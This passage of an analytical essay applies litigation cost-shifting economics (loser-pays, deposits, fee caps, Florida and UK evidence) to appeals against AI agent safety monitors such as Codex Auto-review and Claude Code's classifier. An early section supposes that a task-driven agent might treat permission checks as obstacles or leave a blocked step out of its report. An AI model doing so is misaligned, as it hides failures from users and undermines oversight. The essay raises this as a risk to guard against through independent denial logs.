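Free checks remove that temptation, though not the delay. They also give the operator a reason to economise. In April 2026, OpenAI ran Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. An operator that pays for every check but bears little of the harm from errors might buy a cheaper monitor than its users would want. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either company has done so. Spending less isn't always worse, since Anthropic's two-stage classifier saves money by using its slower stage only when needed.

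Even when monitoring is free, the user pays for a wrongful block, because the agent's retry uses the user's tokens and the rate card has no refund for retries caused by a mistaken denial. The operator earns slightly more from customers who pay by use when its monitor errs, but at half a credit per retry, this is surely too little to influence anyone's decisions. A company could still refund the tokens automatically whenever an override succeeds, which would be a small-scale form of one-way cost shifting. Compensating users for the attention they spent on the block would be much harder.

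### Whether the user hears about the block

Users must know about a blocked action before they can contest it, and they may have to rely on the agent to tell them. Suppose an agent finishes a piece of software, the monitor blocks the last step of putting it online, and the agent reports that the work is complete. The user may not learn that the software is offline until a customer complains, long after a simple approval would have fixed the problem.

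OpenAI optimises Codex to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that this creates pressure to treat a permission check as another obstacle. The same pressure might lead an agent to leave a blocked step out of its report.

It therefore matters that both products record denials independently of what the agent reports. Codex keeps a list of recent denials, and Claude Code keeps one and also notifies the user directly. But Claude Code's list omits actions that were blocked because the classifier returned no usable verdict, which can happen when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. The user has to find those failures in the conversation.

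A notification is also little use when nobody is watching. Companies that run agents unattended can set Claude Code to run their own program after each denial. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes logs of approval decisions and network blocks, among other events, which the company's security staff use to tell expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation. These logs could also help a manager find wrongful blocks that the agent never mentioned.

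An honest agent also doesn't overstate what the user has allowed. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude believes the review has taken place. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the instructions as though a user had written them. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

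### Who can override the monitor

If an agent tries to delete its user's files, the user should decide whether to allow it, because the user knows what the files are worth and loses them if the decision is wrong. The same applies when a user turns the monitor off altogether. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review, and the model made what Sottiaux called an honest mistake.

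At work, the person who approves an action often doesn't bear the loss if it goes wrong. A developer in a hurry may approve a risky change to the company's database, and the company will pay for most of any damage. Employers can restrict what their staff may approve. OpenAI lets administrators set requirements for Codex that users cannot override. In Claude Code, administrators can likewise prohibit an action outright. They can also write softer rules for the classifier, but Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exceptions can override these. An employer that would bear a serious loss should use the outright prohibition.

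A developer whose harmless command is blocked by such a prohibition has to find an administrator, which takes two people's time instead of one. For a command that could at worst waste an hour of computing, the company would probably do better to let the developer decide.

When an agent is about to send a customer's personal data to an outside service, the customer, rather than the developer or the employer, would bear most of the harm but isn't there to refuse. Anthropic's rule against approving such transfers within auto mode gives the customer some protection, but the developer can still leave auto mode and approve the transfer unless the employer has prohibited it.

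## When is an appeal worth filing under each cost rule?

Someone deciding whether to appeal compares what they might win with what they might have to pay. The cost rule changes what they might pay, and therefore who appeals. *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981) compares this effect in lawsuits, deriving the conditions under which a person would sue under the own-costs rule, the loser-pays rule and one-way cost shifting in favour of either side.

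His model fits appeals against AI monitors if the review cost takes the place of the defendant's legal costs.

### The filing conditions

Let *p* be the appellant's estimate of the chance of winning, and *V* what a reversal is worth to them in money. Preparing the appeal costs them *c*, including the value of their time. The review costs *k*, and the deposit, if there is one, is *F*. Assume for now that appellants are risk-neutral, which means they value a 50% chance of €20 at €10.

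Under the own-costs rule, the appellant spends *c* whether they win or lose, and gains *V* with probability *p*. The appeal is worth filing if *pV* exceeds *c*. The free appeals that Anthropic and OpenAI offer today follow this rule, with the operator paying for the review.

Under loser-pays, the appellant has a 1 − *p* chance of losing and owing both costs, so the expected bill is (1 − *p*)(*c* + *k*). With one-way shifting in the appellant's favour, an appellant who loses owes only *c*, so the expected bill falls to (1 − *p*)*c*.

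With a refundable deposit, the appellant always spends *c* and forfeits *F* only if the appeal fails, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*. If the deposit equals the review cost, the condition for filing is the same one Shavell derived for one-way shifting in favour of the defendant, the rule that produced the fewest lawsuits of his four.

Rearranging each condition gives the lowest chance of winning at which an appeal is worth filing. The last column uses an example where a reversal is worth €12, preparation costs €10 and the review costs €5.

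| Rule | Appeal if | Lowest worthwhile *p* | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own costs | *pV* > *c* | *c*/(*V*) | 83% |
| Loser pays | *pV* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *k*) | (*c* + *k*)/(*V* + *c* + *k*) | 56% |
| One-way, for the appellant | *pV* > (1 − *p*)*c* | *c*/(*V* + *c*) | 45% |
| Refundable deposit | *pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*F* | (*c* + *F*)/(*V* + *F*) | 88% if *F* is €5 |

Loser-pays makes more appeals worthwhile here, even though the appellant risks a larger bill. For example, someone with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain €8.40 before costs. Under the own-costs rule they would spend €10 for certain, so they don't appeal. Under loser-pays they have a 30% chance of owing €15, an expected cost of €4.50, so they appeal.

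The opposite holds when more is at stake. If the same reversal is worth €100, an appeal is worth filing when the chance of winning is at least 10% under the own-costs rule and 13% under loser-pays. Shavell shows that loser-pays is cheaper for the claimant whenever their chance of winning exceeds the other side's share of the total costs, a third in this example. In *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, a survey of the economic literature, Katz (1998) concludes that loser-pays encourages small claims with good prospects, while the own-costs rule encourages large claims with poor ones.

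This matters for AI monitors because many wrongful flags do only a little harm. If a reversal is worth €8 and the appeal costs €10 to prepare, nobody appeals under the own-costs rule, even if they are certain to win. Under loser-pays, anyone with a better than 65% chance of winning does. But Katz also points out that these claims are expensive to resolve relative to their importance. Here, the two sides would spend €15 between them to correct €8 of harm.

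### Ten thousand flagged accounts

Suppose a monitor closes 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. On appeal, a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrongful closures and 5% of the correct ones. Half the users in each group value their account at €20 and half at €200. An appeal costs €5 to prepare and €20 to review, and all users know their own chance of winning.

| Rule | Appeals | Review bill | Wrongful flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Operator's net cost |
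|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free review | 5,500 | €110,000 | 800 | 225 | €110,000 |
| One-way, for the appellant | 5,500 | €110,000 | 800 | 225 | €115,125 |
| €5 deposit | 5,500 | €110,000 | 800 | 225 | €87,625 |
| €10 deposit | 1,000 | €20,000 | 800 | 0 | €18,000 |
| Loser pays | 1,000 | €20,000 | 800 | 0 | €20,000 |
| €20 fee, no refund | 500 | €10,000 | 400 | 0 | €0 |

The net cost includes deposits and fees the operator keeps and costs it repays to winners. It excludes any harm violators do after they get their accounts back.

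When review is free, all the users the monitor wronged appeal. The 4,500 violators who value their account at €200 also appeal, because a 5% chance of €200 is worth €10 and the appeal costs them only €5. Their appeals account for more than four-fifths of the review bill.

A loser-pays rule removes the incentive for violators to appeal. A violator has a 95% chance of paying the €25 fee, an expected cost of €23.75 for a chance of winning worth €10. A wronged user has a 20% chance of paying it, so they expect to pay €5, the same as a free appeal costs them. The review bill falls by €90,000, and the reviewer still corrects the same 800 mistakes.

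With the same monitor and reviewer, the overturn rate rises from 19% under free review to 80% under loser-pays. Comparing two operators' overturn rates therefore requires knowing what each charges for an appeal.

A €5 deposit raises a violator's expected cost to €9.75, which is 25 cents too little to deter them. Any deposit above €5.26 would deter them, and wronged users with €20 at stake would keep appealing until the deposit reached €55. A non-refundable fee has to be between €5 and €11 to deter violators without also deterring these wronged users. The operator has far more room for error with a deposit because violators nearly always forfeit it and wronged users usually get it back.

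The €20 fee is outside that range. A wronged user with €20 at stake would pay €25 in total for a chance worth €16, so 500 of the 1,000 wronged users give up.

Each of these appeals costs €25 to prepare and review and recovers an expected €16, so it fails Posner's test if the user's own loss is the only harm. This is an argument for discouraging them. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) makes the general point that claimants count only their own expenses, so other things equal they sue too often. But claimants also ignore the benefit to other users when an appeal uncovers a systemic error. If each of the 500 appeals were worth more than €9 to other people, the operator would be wrong to discourage them.

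People file the same appeals under loser-pays and the €10 deposit, but the two rules treat them differently afterwards. The 800 winners get back the €5 they spent under loser-pays but not under the deposit. The reviewer also rejects 200 people who did nothing wrong. Loser-pays charges each of them €25, on top of the lost account, while the deposit leaves them €15 out of pocket. Shavell suggests that the case for repaying winners rests on the ruling showing who was right, and he would give that case weight only where the parties see the ruling that way. Someone cleared of misconduct probably does, but an innocent person who loses will find the bill especially unfair.

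### Appellants who misjudge their chances

The example assumes that violators know they will probably lose. If they are a little too optimistic, a small deposit no longer deters them. A violator who values the account at €200 has a 5% chance of winning, but with a €10 deposit they will appeal if they think their chance is above 7%. That threshold rises to 11% under loser-pays and 22% with a €50 deposit.

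If all 4,500 of these violators were that optimistic under loser-pays, the reviewer would again face 5,500 appeals. The losers would owe €89,500 of the €110,000 review bill. That would protect the operator's budget if the operator could collect from people whose accounts it has closed, but wronged users would still wait in the longer queue.

A large deposit helps deter violators who overestimate their chance of winning, but it also deters innocent users who underestimate theirs. Suppose a wronged user has €20 at stake and an 80% chance of winning. They will pay a €10 deposit as long as they think their chance is above 50%, but they will pay a €50 deposit only if they think it is above 79%, so even slight pessimism would stop them from appealing. An operator can't protect against both mistakes by adjusting the deposit alone.

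Now suppose users don't know why the monitor flagged them, so they can't tell which group they belong to. Each can only assume the average chance of winning, 12.5%. Under loser-pays or with a €10 deposit, all 5,000 users with €200 at stake appeal, and nobody with €20 at stake does. The monitor wronged only a tenth of those who appeal, the same share as among all flagged accounts. The cost rule now filters users only by how much they have at stake and no longer separates strong appeals from weak ones.

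This is an extreme case, since most innocent people have some idea that they are innocent. But it shows why an operator that charges for failed appeals also needs to explain its verdicts. The developer in Kazakhstan who said that OpenAI never named a rule would have had little basis for deciding whether to risk a deposit.

An explanation can also be worth a good deal to the user. Without one, a user with €200 at stake expects to gain about €3 from appealing under loser-pays. With one, they can choose to appeal only if they are among the tenth who were wronged, which raises the expected gain to €15.50. The operator also benefits, because the review bill falls from €100,000 to €20,000 when all users know whether they were wronged.

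A halfway measure is to let appellants see the evidence after filing and withdraw before the review starts. Katz describes Cornell's work, which treats a lawsuit as a financial option because the claimant can drop it at each stage. Starting a lawsuit may therefore be worthwhile even if the odds look poor at first. Loser-pays makes this option more valuable by widening the gap between winning and losing. Free withdrawal would therefore attract more people to the first stage, which is harmless if showing them the evidence costs little.

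### Risk and wealth

Most people dislike uncertainty, at least when the sums are large for them. Shavell illustrates this with a claimant who has $5,000 and can spend $1,000 on a chance to win $10,000. A claimant indifferent to risk would sue if their chance of winning exceeded 10%. Shavell's claimant is cautious, with satisfaction that rises with the square root of their wealth, and needs a chance of about 13.5%.

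Caution matters more under loser-pays because the stakes are higher. Under the own-costs rule, the difference between winning and losing is *V*. Loser-pays adds both sides' costs, which raises the difference from €20 to €45 for a user who values an account at €20. This would hardly change anything in the 10,000-account case, since a wronged user has a good chance of winning and risks only €25.

Under loser-pays, a user's savings could decide whether they appeal if the reviewer were an outside body that charged €500. A wronged user with €200 at stake and an 80% chance of winning would have an expected gain of €160 and an expected bill of €101. By the same square-root formula, a user with €1,000 in the bank would appeal and one with €550 would not, even though their cases are identical. Both would appeal if the review were free.

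The value *V* also depends on wealth, because it measures what a person would pay to get the account back. A student who can spare only €20 may need the account as much as a consultant who would pay €200. Some of the users whom the €20 fee shuts out may therefore have a low *V* because they have less money, which weakens the efficiency argument for excluding them.

A firm could take on the risk for many appellants by paying their deposits in return for a share of what the successful ones recover, much as some lawyers work for a share of the award, called a contingency fee. *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation* found in a laboratory experiment that combining contingency fees with a loser-pays rule gave lawyers the best incentive to work hard but also increased frivolous lawsuits.

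### Why loser-pays can make each appeal more expensive

So far we have treated costs as fixed, but an appellant can spend an hour or a week on an appeal. In *An Economic Analysis of Alternative Fee Shifting Systems*, Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar (1984) let both sides choose how much to spend and assumed that spending more improves a party's chance of winning. They proved that when a case goes to a ruling, the two sides together spend more under loser-pays than under the own-costs rule.

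Katz gives two reasons for this. The loser pays both sides' costs, so more is at stake. Extra legal work also seems cheaper to a party that expects to win, because it expects the other side to pay for it. If both sides think the claimant has a 90% chance of winning, an additional dollar of legal work costs the claimant only 10 cents in expectation and the defendant 90 cents, so the party with the stronger case has more incentive to spend.

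Suppose a wronged user with €200 at stake and an 80% chance of winning could raise that chance to 84% by spending another €10 on evidence. Under the own-costs rule, the extra four percentage points are worth €8, so the user doesn't buy the evidence. Under loser-pays, they are worth €9, because winning also saves the user the €25 of costs that a loser would owe. The user pays for the evidence only if the appeal fails, so its expected cost is €1.60 and it is worth buying.

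The increase could be large. Katz (1987) estimated that switching American civil litigation from the own-costs rule to loser-pays would raise spending per case by about 125%. His estimate comes from a simplified model, not from observing such a switch. For the model, he used figures on how much litigants spend, and how their spending responds to the stakes, from a University of Wisconsin research project.

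If preparation and review both cost 125% more in the 10,000-account case, at €11.25 and €45, all the wronged users would still appeal under loser-pays, assuming their chances stayed the same. The review bill would rise from €20,000 to €45,000, still far less than the €110,000 that free review costs, because the saving comes from the violators who don't appeal.

The estimate probably overstates the effect for most appeals against a monitor, since neither side hires a lawyer. How much each side can usefully spend also depends on the dispute. Katz reports Plott's result that loser-pays has no effect on spending if effort can't change the outcome, and raises spending without limit if only effort determines the outcome. A user contesting a ban over their location can send a passport but little else. A security tester who has to show that a suspicious request was legitimate could collect evidence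 for days.

Higher spending also complicates Shavell's filing conditions, which treat costs as fixed. When costs can vary, Braeutigam and colleagues can't say whether loser-pays raises or lowers how strong a case must be to be worth bringing. They also find that one-way shifting increases combined spending, even when it favours defendants and is meant to discourage nuisance suits. In that case, the increase in the defendant's spending exceeds any reduction in the claimant's.

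Loser-pays may restrain spending in one situation, when one side can easily run up the other's costs. Katz notes that American litigants can send each other long standard lists of questions that cost little to write and a great deal to answer. A user could do the same to an operator by asking for every log entry about an account. A user who might have to pay for the answer has a reason to ask for less.

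A limit on what the loser owes removes much of the incentive to overspend. For example, a tariff could pay winners €5, however much they spent, and charge losers €20 for the review. The user considering the extra evidence would still gain €9 from it but would now pay the full €10 themselves, so they wouldn't buy it. Violators would face the same €25 bill as before and still wouldn't appeal.

Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2015) found in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation* that loser-pays with a cap on recoverable costs leads to fewer lawsuits than the own-costs rule and may also lower expected spending on litigation. In their model, once both sides have spent more than the cap, each pays for any further effort in full. But more is still at stake than under the own-costs rule, and this encourages some extra spending, so any saving has to come from lawsuits that are never filed.

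If the cap meant that a losing appellant owed only €5 towards the review in the 10,000-account case, a violator with €200 at stake would expect to pay €9.50 for a chance worth €10. All 4,500 such violators would then find it worth appealing again. An operator that sets a low charge out of kindness may therefore gain very little from it, as with the €5 deposit.

### Charging only those who lose clearly

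The 10,000-account case has no borderline appeals. Wronged users have an 80% chance of winning and violators have a 5% chance, so almost any sensible charge separates them. *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* (Bebchuk and Chang, 1994) studies what happens when cases range continuously from weak to strong and the court sometimes errs.

If claimants could predict the ruling perfectly, loser-pays would be ideal, because everyone who deserved to win would sue and recover their costs, and nobody else would sue. Bebchuk and Chang show that when claimants can't predict the ruling perfectly, no rule based only on who won can deter all the weak cases and keep all the strong ones across different stakes and costs.

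Suppose an appellant only just deserves to win, and the reviewer is equally likely to reject or reinstate them. A well-designed rule would make this person indifferent about appealing, so that everyone with a better case appeals and everyone with a worse one doesn't. If the account is worth €20, they expect to gain €10, so the expected cost of appealing should also be €10. A free appeal costs them only €5, so some people with undeserving cases appeal too. Loser-pays raises the expected cost to €12.50, which deters some people with deserving cases.

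The right amount is €10. The operator can reach it by having appellants pay their own €5 and charging them the €20 review cost only when they lose by a wide margin. This borderline appellant should have a 25% chance of paying the charge, which adds €5 on average. They lose half the time, so the operator would charge them only in the clearer half of those losses.

The margin is evidence of what the appellant knew. Someone who loses badly could probably tell beforehand that their case was weak, whereas someone who loses narrowly may well have believed in it. The idea is old. Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno (2016) mention in *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* that ancient Athens penalised a losing party only if it failed to win a minimum number of the jury's votes.

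A charge of this kind can't deter every weak appeal over a valuable account. If the account is worth €200, the borderline appellant expects to gain €100. Paying for both the preparation and the review, win or lose, would cost them only €25. Bebchuk and Chang prove that when costs are this small relative to the stakes, no way of shifting them can deter all the weak cases. A deposit could in principle, because it is not tied to the review cost, but it would have to be €190. Few users could risk that much, and an operator would do better to accept some weak appeals.

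This rule also has practical difficulties. The reviewer has to report how clear the case was as well as who won, and the operator needs those reports to be well calibrated. If the reviewer is always confident, the rule becomes ordinary loser-pays. The parties may also start to argue about the margin. Katz points to Rule 11, which lets American federal courts penalise frivolous filings and has itself produced substantial litigation. Even so, he considers the case for charging only clear losers stronger than the case for charging all losers.

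Whether the loser should pay may depend on how much the proceedings cost. In Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno's model, loser-pays leads to more accurate rulings than the own-costs rule when court fees are low, and to less accurate ones when they are high. They also find that the best rule may be an intermediate one, in which the court shifts costs only if the evidence is strong enough. An operator would then have more reason to charge losers for a quick check by a model than for an expensive hearing before an outside body.

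### Reversing a verdict before the reviewer rules

Most lawsuits end in a settlement. Similarly, an operator that decides an appeal isn't worth contesting can restore the account before the reviewer rules. This saves the cost of the review, so it is often the best outcome when the monitor has obviously made a mistake.

When review is free to the appellant, though, the operator may also give in to weak appeals. Suppose it expects reinstating one violator to cost it €15. Contesting the appeal costs €20 for the review plus a 5% chance of losing the €15, for an expected cost of €20.75. Giving in costs €15, so the operator restores the account. If users learn this, an appeal becomes almost certain to succeed, and all 9,000 violators will find it worthwhile to file one.

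Under loser-pays, contesting the same appeal costs the operator only €2 in expectation, because the violator will almost certainly pay for the review, so the operator can afford to contest it. Katz describes a similar result by Rosenberg and Shavell for lawsuits that people bring only to extract a settlement, but adds that it holds only when the defendant can recognise such a suit without a trial. Similarly, an operator that can't tell weak appeals from strong ones before the review wouldn't know which to contest.

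In disputes over money, the parties have more room to bargain, but loser-pays can make it harder for them to agree. For example, a business might claim $10,000 from an operator for a wrongful suspension. Shavell works through a dispute of this size in which the claimant would spend $1,000 on a trial and the defendant $1,500. The defendant puts the claimant's chance of winning at 50% and the claimant puts it at 72%, so their estimates of the claim's value differ by $2,200.

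Under the own-costs rule, the two sides would save $2,500 by avoiding a trial. This is more than the gap between them, so there is a sum that both would accept. Under loser-pays, because each side is optimistic about winning, the claimant expects to pay only 28% of the total costs and the defendant only 50%. Together they expect to save only $1,950 by settling, which is less than the gap, so they go to trial.

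Later research makes this result less certain. Katz points out that the extra risk under loser-pays pushes cautious people towards a deal, and that the higher costs also encourage settlement. He concludes that theory alone can't show which effect is larger. In Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno's model, each side takes into account that the other has evidence it hasn't seen, and both adjust their offers when the rule changes. A well-designed rule then leaves the share of cases that settle unchanged. *Optional Fee-Shifting* (Emons, Lenhard and Parisi, 2025) finds that, when both sides have similar costs, letting the defendant choose between the own-costs rule and loser-pays reduces litigation more than either rule on its own, presumably because a defendant who knows it did nothing wrong has less to fear from loser-pays.

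Experimental results are also mixed. Katz describes an experiment by Coursey and Stanley in which pairs of students at the University of Wyoming bargained over tokens that they could exchange for cash. If they failed to agree, a random draw divided the tokens and the experimenters took 40% of the total value as the cost of a trial. The pairs settled more often when the loser of the draw paid this cost than when they shared it. But all the students knew the odds, so none could have the over-optimism that prevents a deal in Shavell's example. *The British American Rules*, another bargaining experiment, found no difference in how often people settled, but claimants with a good chance of winning got better settlements under loser-pays.

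Early reversals also affect the operator's incentives. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, explains that settling lowers a defendant's expected costs and so weakens its reason to avoid causing harm, although another effect works the other way. An operator that pays only when a reviewer rules against it could avoid paying for its most obvious mistakes by restoring those accounts before a ruling. Users would get their accounts back sooner, which might encourage more of them to appeal.

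Restoring accounts before a ruling would also lower the published overturn rate. Under loser-pays in the 10,000-account case, reviewers reverse 800 of the 1,000 verdicts that users appeal, an overturn rate of 80%. If the operator restored 600 of those 800 accounts before a ruling, reviewers would decide 400 appeals and reverse 200 of them. The overturn rate would fall to 50%, even though the monitor had made just as many mistakes.

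## What happened when courts and tribunals changed who pays?

In theory, loser-pays discourages weak claims, encourages strong ones and makes each case more expensive. Testing this requires a place that changed its cost rule while little else changed, and such places are rare. The best-studied example is Florida, which adopted loser-pays for medical malpractice claims in 1980 and dropped it in 1985.

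### Florida: loser-pays for medical malpractice

Florida's doctors asked for the loser-pays rule, and the Florida Medical Association told the legislature it would discourage claims of little merit, Vargo (1993) reports in *The American Rule on Attorney Fee Allocation*. But the law exempted insolvent losers. The rule therefore worked as one-way cost shifting for patients with no assets, who could collect legal fees from the doctor if they won but owed nothing if they lost.

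The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes published the first study in 1990. They had about 8,050 claims from Florida insurers, two-thirds of them under loser-pays, plus an older set from 1975 to 1978. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) quotes their main figures. Claimants dropped 43.5% of claims under the own-costs rule and 53.9% under loser-pays. Among the remaining claims, the share that settled rose from 81.1% to 87.6%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all claims reaching a ruling fell by almost half, from 10.7% to 5.7%.

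*Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) found that plaintiffs whose claims survived won more often at trial, received higher awards and got larger settlements. The win rate rose from 11.4% to 21.6%. The average judgment across all litigated cases, including those the plaintiff lost, rose from $25,190 to $69,390. Most of that increase came from the higher win rate, since the average award among winners rose by only about half.

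Hughes and Snyder concluded that the quality of the claims must have improved. Katz notes that they also allowed for another explanation, that the higher cost of litigation deterred claims with small damages. Either explanation fits the higher awards, but the first fits the higher win rate better, unless small claims also tend to be weak.

Helland and Yoon went back to the Florida records with a larger data set of 59,573 claims. They kept the claims that patients had filed in court and that closed between 1976 and 1989. They left out injuries from the year before each rule change, because those patients might have timed their lawsuits to choose which rule applied.

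| | Earlier studies: own costs | Earlier studies: loser pays | Helland and Yoon: own costs | Helland and Yoon: loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 43.5% | 53.9% | 35.6% | 32.9% |
| Remaining claims settled | 81.1% | 87.6% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| Trials won by the plaintiff | 11.4% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

Both data sets show plaintiffs winning more often under loser-pays, but they differ on how often claims were dropped or settled before trial. In Helland and Yoon's data, claimants under loser-pays dropped slightly fewer claims and settled less, so the share of filed claims that went to a ruling rose from about 13% to 17%. The difference in drops remained when Helland and Yoon applied the earlier study's sample restrictions. One possible reason the results differ is that many of Snyder and Hughes's own-costs claims dated from the mid-1970s, when fewer claims settled anyway,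 so part of the apparent effect of loser-pays may have been a trend over time.

Loser-pays could change the average award by changing which cases go to trial, even if it made no difference to the award in any individual case. Among claims that weren't dropped, 20.5% went to trial under the own-costs rule and 25.7% under loser-pays. If loser-pays only adds trials and never prevents one, about a fifth of the trials under it would not otherwise have taken place, but nobody can tell which ones. Helland and Yoon therefore work out the range of possible effects by comparing the loser-pays trials with the own-costs trials twice, once without the fifth with the highest awards and once without the fifth with the lowest.

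The median award was $225,071 under the own-costs rule and between $334,639 and $685,172 under loser-pays, so it rose even at the low end of that range. The average award could have fallen by $149,601 or risen by $596,035. The average settlement clearly rose. The abstract of the published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, reports only the increase in settlements.

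This method assumes that loser-pays never leads people to settle a case that would otherwise have gone to trial. The assumption comes from the economic models that the data are supposed to test, and it is hard to reconcile with Snyder and Hughes's finding that settlement became more common. It would also be wrong if fear of a larger bill led cautious people to settle.

The evidence on spending is mixed too. Snyder and Hughes estimated that defendants spent $13,214 more on each trial and $7,632 more on each settled claim, in 1980 dollars. Helland and Yoon could not establish that average costs changed.

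By 1985 the doctors wanted the rule repealed. A court had ordered one Florida doctor to pay a multi-million-dollar legal fee, which made national headlines. But some claimants seem to have wanted to keep the rule. Among patients injured in 1984, Helland and Yoon found a jump in lawsuits in August and September 1985, just before the own-costs rule returned in October. People with strong cases or no assets to lose would have had good reason to sue before the change.

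### England: a cap on the loser's bill

England already had a loser-pays rule, and a reform in 2010 weakened it in one court. What is now the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000. The High Court, which hears the same kinds of dispute, kept full recovery. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) uses data collected by hand from more than 2,000 case files from both courts, covering 2007 to 2013.

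In theory, the cap could have led to more lawsuits or fewer, because it reduces both what plaintiffs owe if they lose and what they recover if they win. Helmers and colleagues expected it to matter most in patent cases, which are complex and expensive, whereas a trademark dispute might never cost £50,000. So they compared patent filings with other filings in the capped court and checked whether the same difference had appeared in the High Court. If patent lawsuits had become more common for some unrelated reason, the increase should have appeared in both courts.

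Patent filings in the capped court rose on both comparisons. After the reform, smaller plaintiffs won less often and settled more often, while larger plaintiffs spent less on each case. This suggests that unlimited liability had been keeping some weaker claims out of court. But the win rate could have fallen even if the same people had sued, because the cap also affects which cases settle before reaching a judge.

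The High Court is an imperfect comparison because plaintiffs could choose between the two courts. If some moved their patent cases to the capped court, filings would have risen there and fallen in the High Court without any new litigation.

These results are compatible with the model by Carbonara and colleagues, in which capped loser-pays produces fewer lawsuits than the own-costs rule. England's reform replaced full loser-pays with a capped version, which made losing cheaper.

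Potter Clarkson's *Tackling unpredictability in legal costs* describes a three-year pilot, begun in January 2024, that extends capped costs to a High Court scheme for simpler cases and may provide more evidence. The rules proposed for Europe's Unified Patent Court scale the cap to the value of the case. Helmers and colleagues give the lowest cap as €38,000, for cases worth up to €250,000, and the highest as €2 million, for cases worth €50 million or more. An operator could similarly charge less to contest a brief suspension than the closure of a company's account.

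### Great Britain: fees for employment tribunals

In July 2013 the British government began charging workers to bring claims against their employers in employment tribunals. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, a claim for unpaid wages cost £390 in total and a claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination cost £1,200. Workers paid part on filing and the rest for the hearing, though those of limited means could apply for a reduction. Two large employers' organisations welcomed the fees as a way to reduce weak and vexatious claims.

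Adams and Prassl report in *Vexatious Claims* that claims dropped by nearly 80% within a year of the fees being introduced. Claims recovered after the fees ended in July 2017, rising from about 4,300 individual claims a quarter before that date to 9,252 in the first quarter of 2018, according to Hynes. Neither the economy nor better behaviour by employers easily explains both the fall and the rise.

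The success rate fell, but it should have risen if the fees had mostly deterred weak claims. myBarrister's *Success rate at employment tribunals declines with increase in the cost of fees* cites Ministry of Justice figures of 11% in 2012/13 and around 6% in the third quarter of 2015/16. If the number of successful claims had stayed the same while the total fell by 79%, the success rate would have risen to about 52%.

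The success rate is an imperfect test because it leaves out strong claims that employers settle. Suppose workers bring 500 strong claims, each with an 80% chance of winning, and 500 weak ones, each with a 5% chance. If all of them reach a ruling, 42.5% succeed. Now suppose a fee deters 400 of the weak claims and no strong ones, but employers settle 450 of the strong claims. The tribunal rules on 50 strong claims and 100 weak ones, and only 30% succeed, even though the fee deterred only weak claims. The government did intend the fees to encourage early settlement. A difference between a single quarter and a full year could also reflect chance or a change in the mix of claims.

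The low value of some claims is better evidence that the fees blocked good ones. Abi Adams says in the University of Oxford's *Oxford study shows UK employment tribunal fees deny workers access to justice* that the average award for some kinds of claim, such as unlawful deductions from wages, was as low as £600. A worker who pays £390 to pursue £600 needs at least a 65% chance of winning to break even on average, even if the claim takes no time and the employer always pays what it owes. If winners got the fee back, the worker would need only a 39% chance.

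Adams and Prassl applied this reasoning to a 2013 survey of people who had brought tribunal claims. According to a summary in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, a large share of the successful claimants would have lost money overall if they had had to pay the fees. For them, dropping a strong claim would have been the sensible choice. The calculation uses past claimants to predict how others would react, so it isn't direct evidence that anyone gave up.

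The fall in claims differed greatly by type, partly in line with this explanation. Claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay fell by 85%, compared with 46% for disability discrimination, according to HRreview's *Tribunal fees have resulted in a 79% drop in sex discrimination claims*. The disability claims carried the higher fee but were probably worth more to the people bringing them. The size of the award can't explain everything, though, because sex discrimination claims also carried the higher fee, and women brought only 1,222 of them in early 2014, compared with 6,017 a year earlier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These breakdowns come from a report by the Trades Union Congress, which used official figures but represents British trade unions and so had an interest in the outcome.

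The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and in July 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that they were unlawful because they denied people access to justice. The University of Oxford's *A Journey to Justice* says that Adams and Prassl's conclusions played a key part in the challenge. The judgment concerns a public tribunal and places no duty on a private company that reviews its own bans. But the economic argument applies to any fee, since a person may be able to afford an appeal and still have no reason to bring it.

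### Fixed schedules and private contracts

Alaska has had a form of loser-pays since 1900, when the US Congress set up its territorial courts. A schedule sets how much a winning plaintiff recovers towards legal fees. In the 1993 version that Vargo describes, a plaintiff who won a contested trial received 20% of the first $25,000 of the judgment and 10% of the rest, which came to $12,500 on a judgment of $100,000. A plaintiff who won the same sum without a trial received $10,500.

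Like any tariff, the schedule gives winners less reason to overspend, but it didn't end arguments about costs. The rule let the judge decide how much a winning defendant could recover. In 1974, the state's bar association called for repeal, and its president described legal fees as "the single most appealed issue in civil cases in Alaska." An operator that repays winners would want a simple way to set the amount, so that nobody files a second appeal over it.

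Alaska's experience is little help in judging how loser-pays affects the number of claims, because the state has no recent period under another rule. Company contracts are a different kind of evidence, because companies can choose the rule they expect to work best. *The English Versus the American Rule on Attorney Fees* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2013) examined 2,347 contracts that large public companies had disclosed to investors. In 40% of them, the parties kept the own-costs rule. About as many contracts used loser-pays, and the remaining fifth or so used something in between, such as one-way cost shifting.

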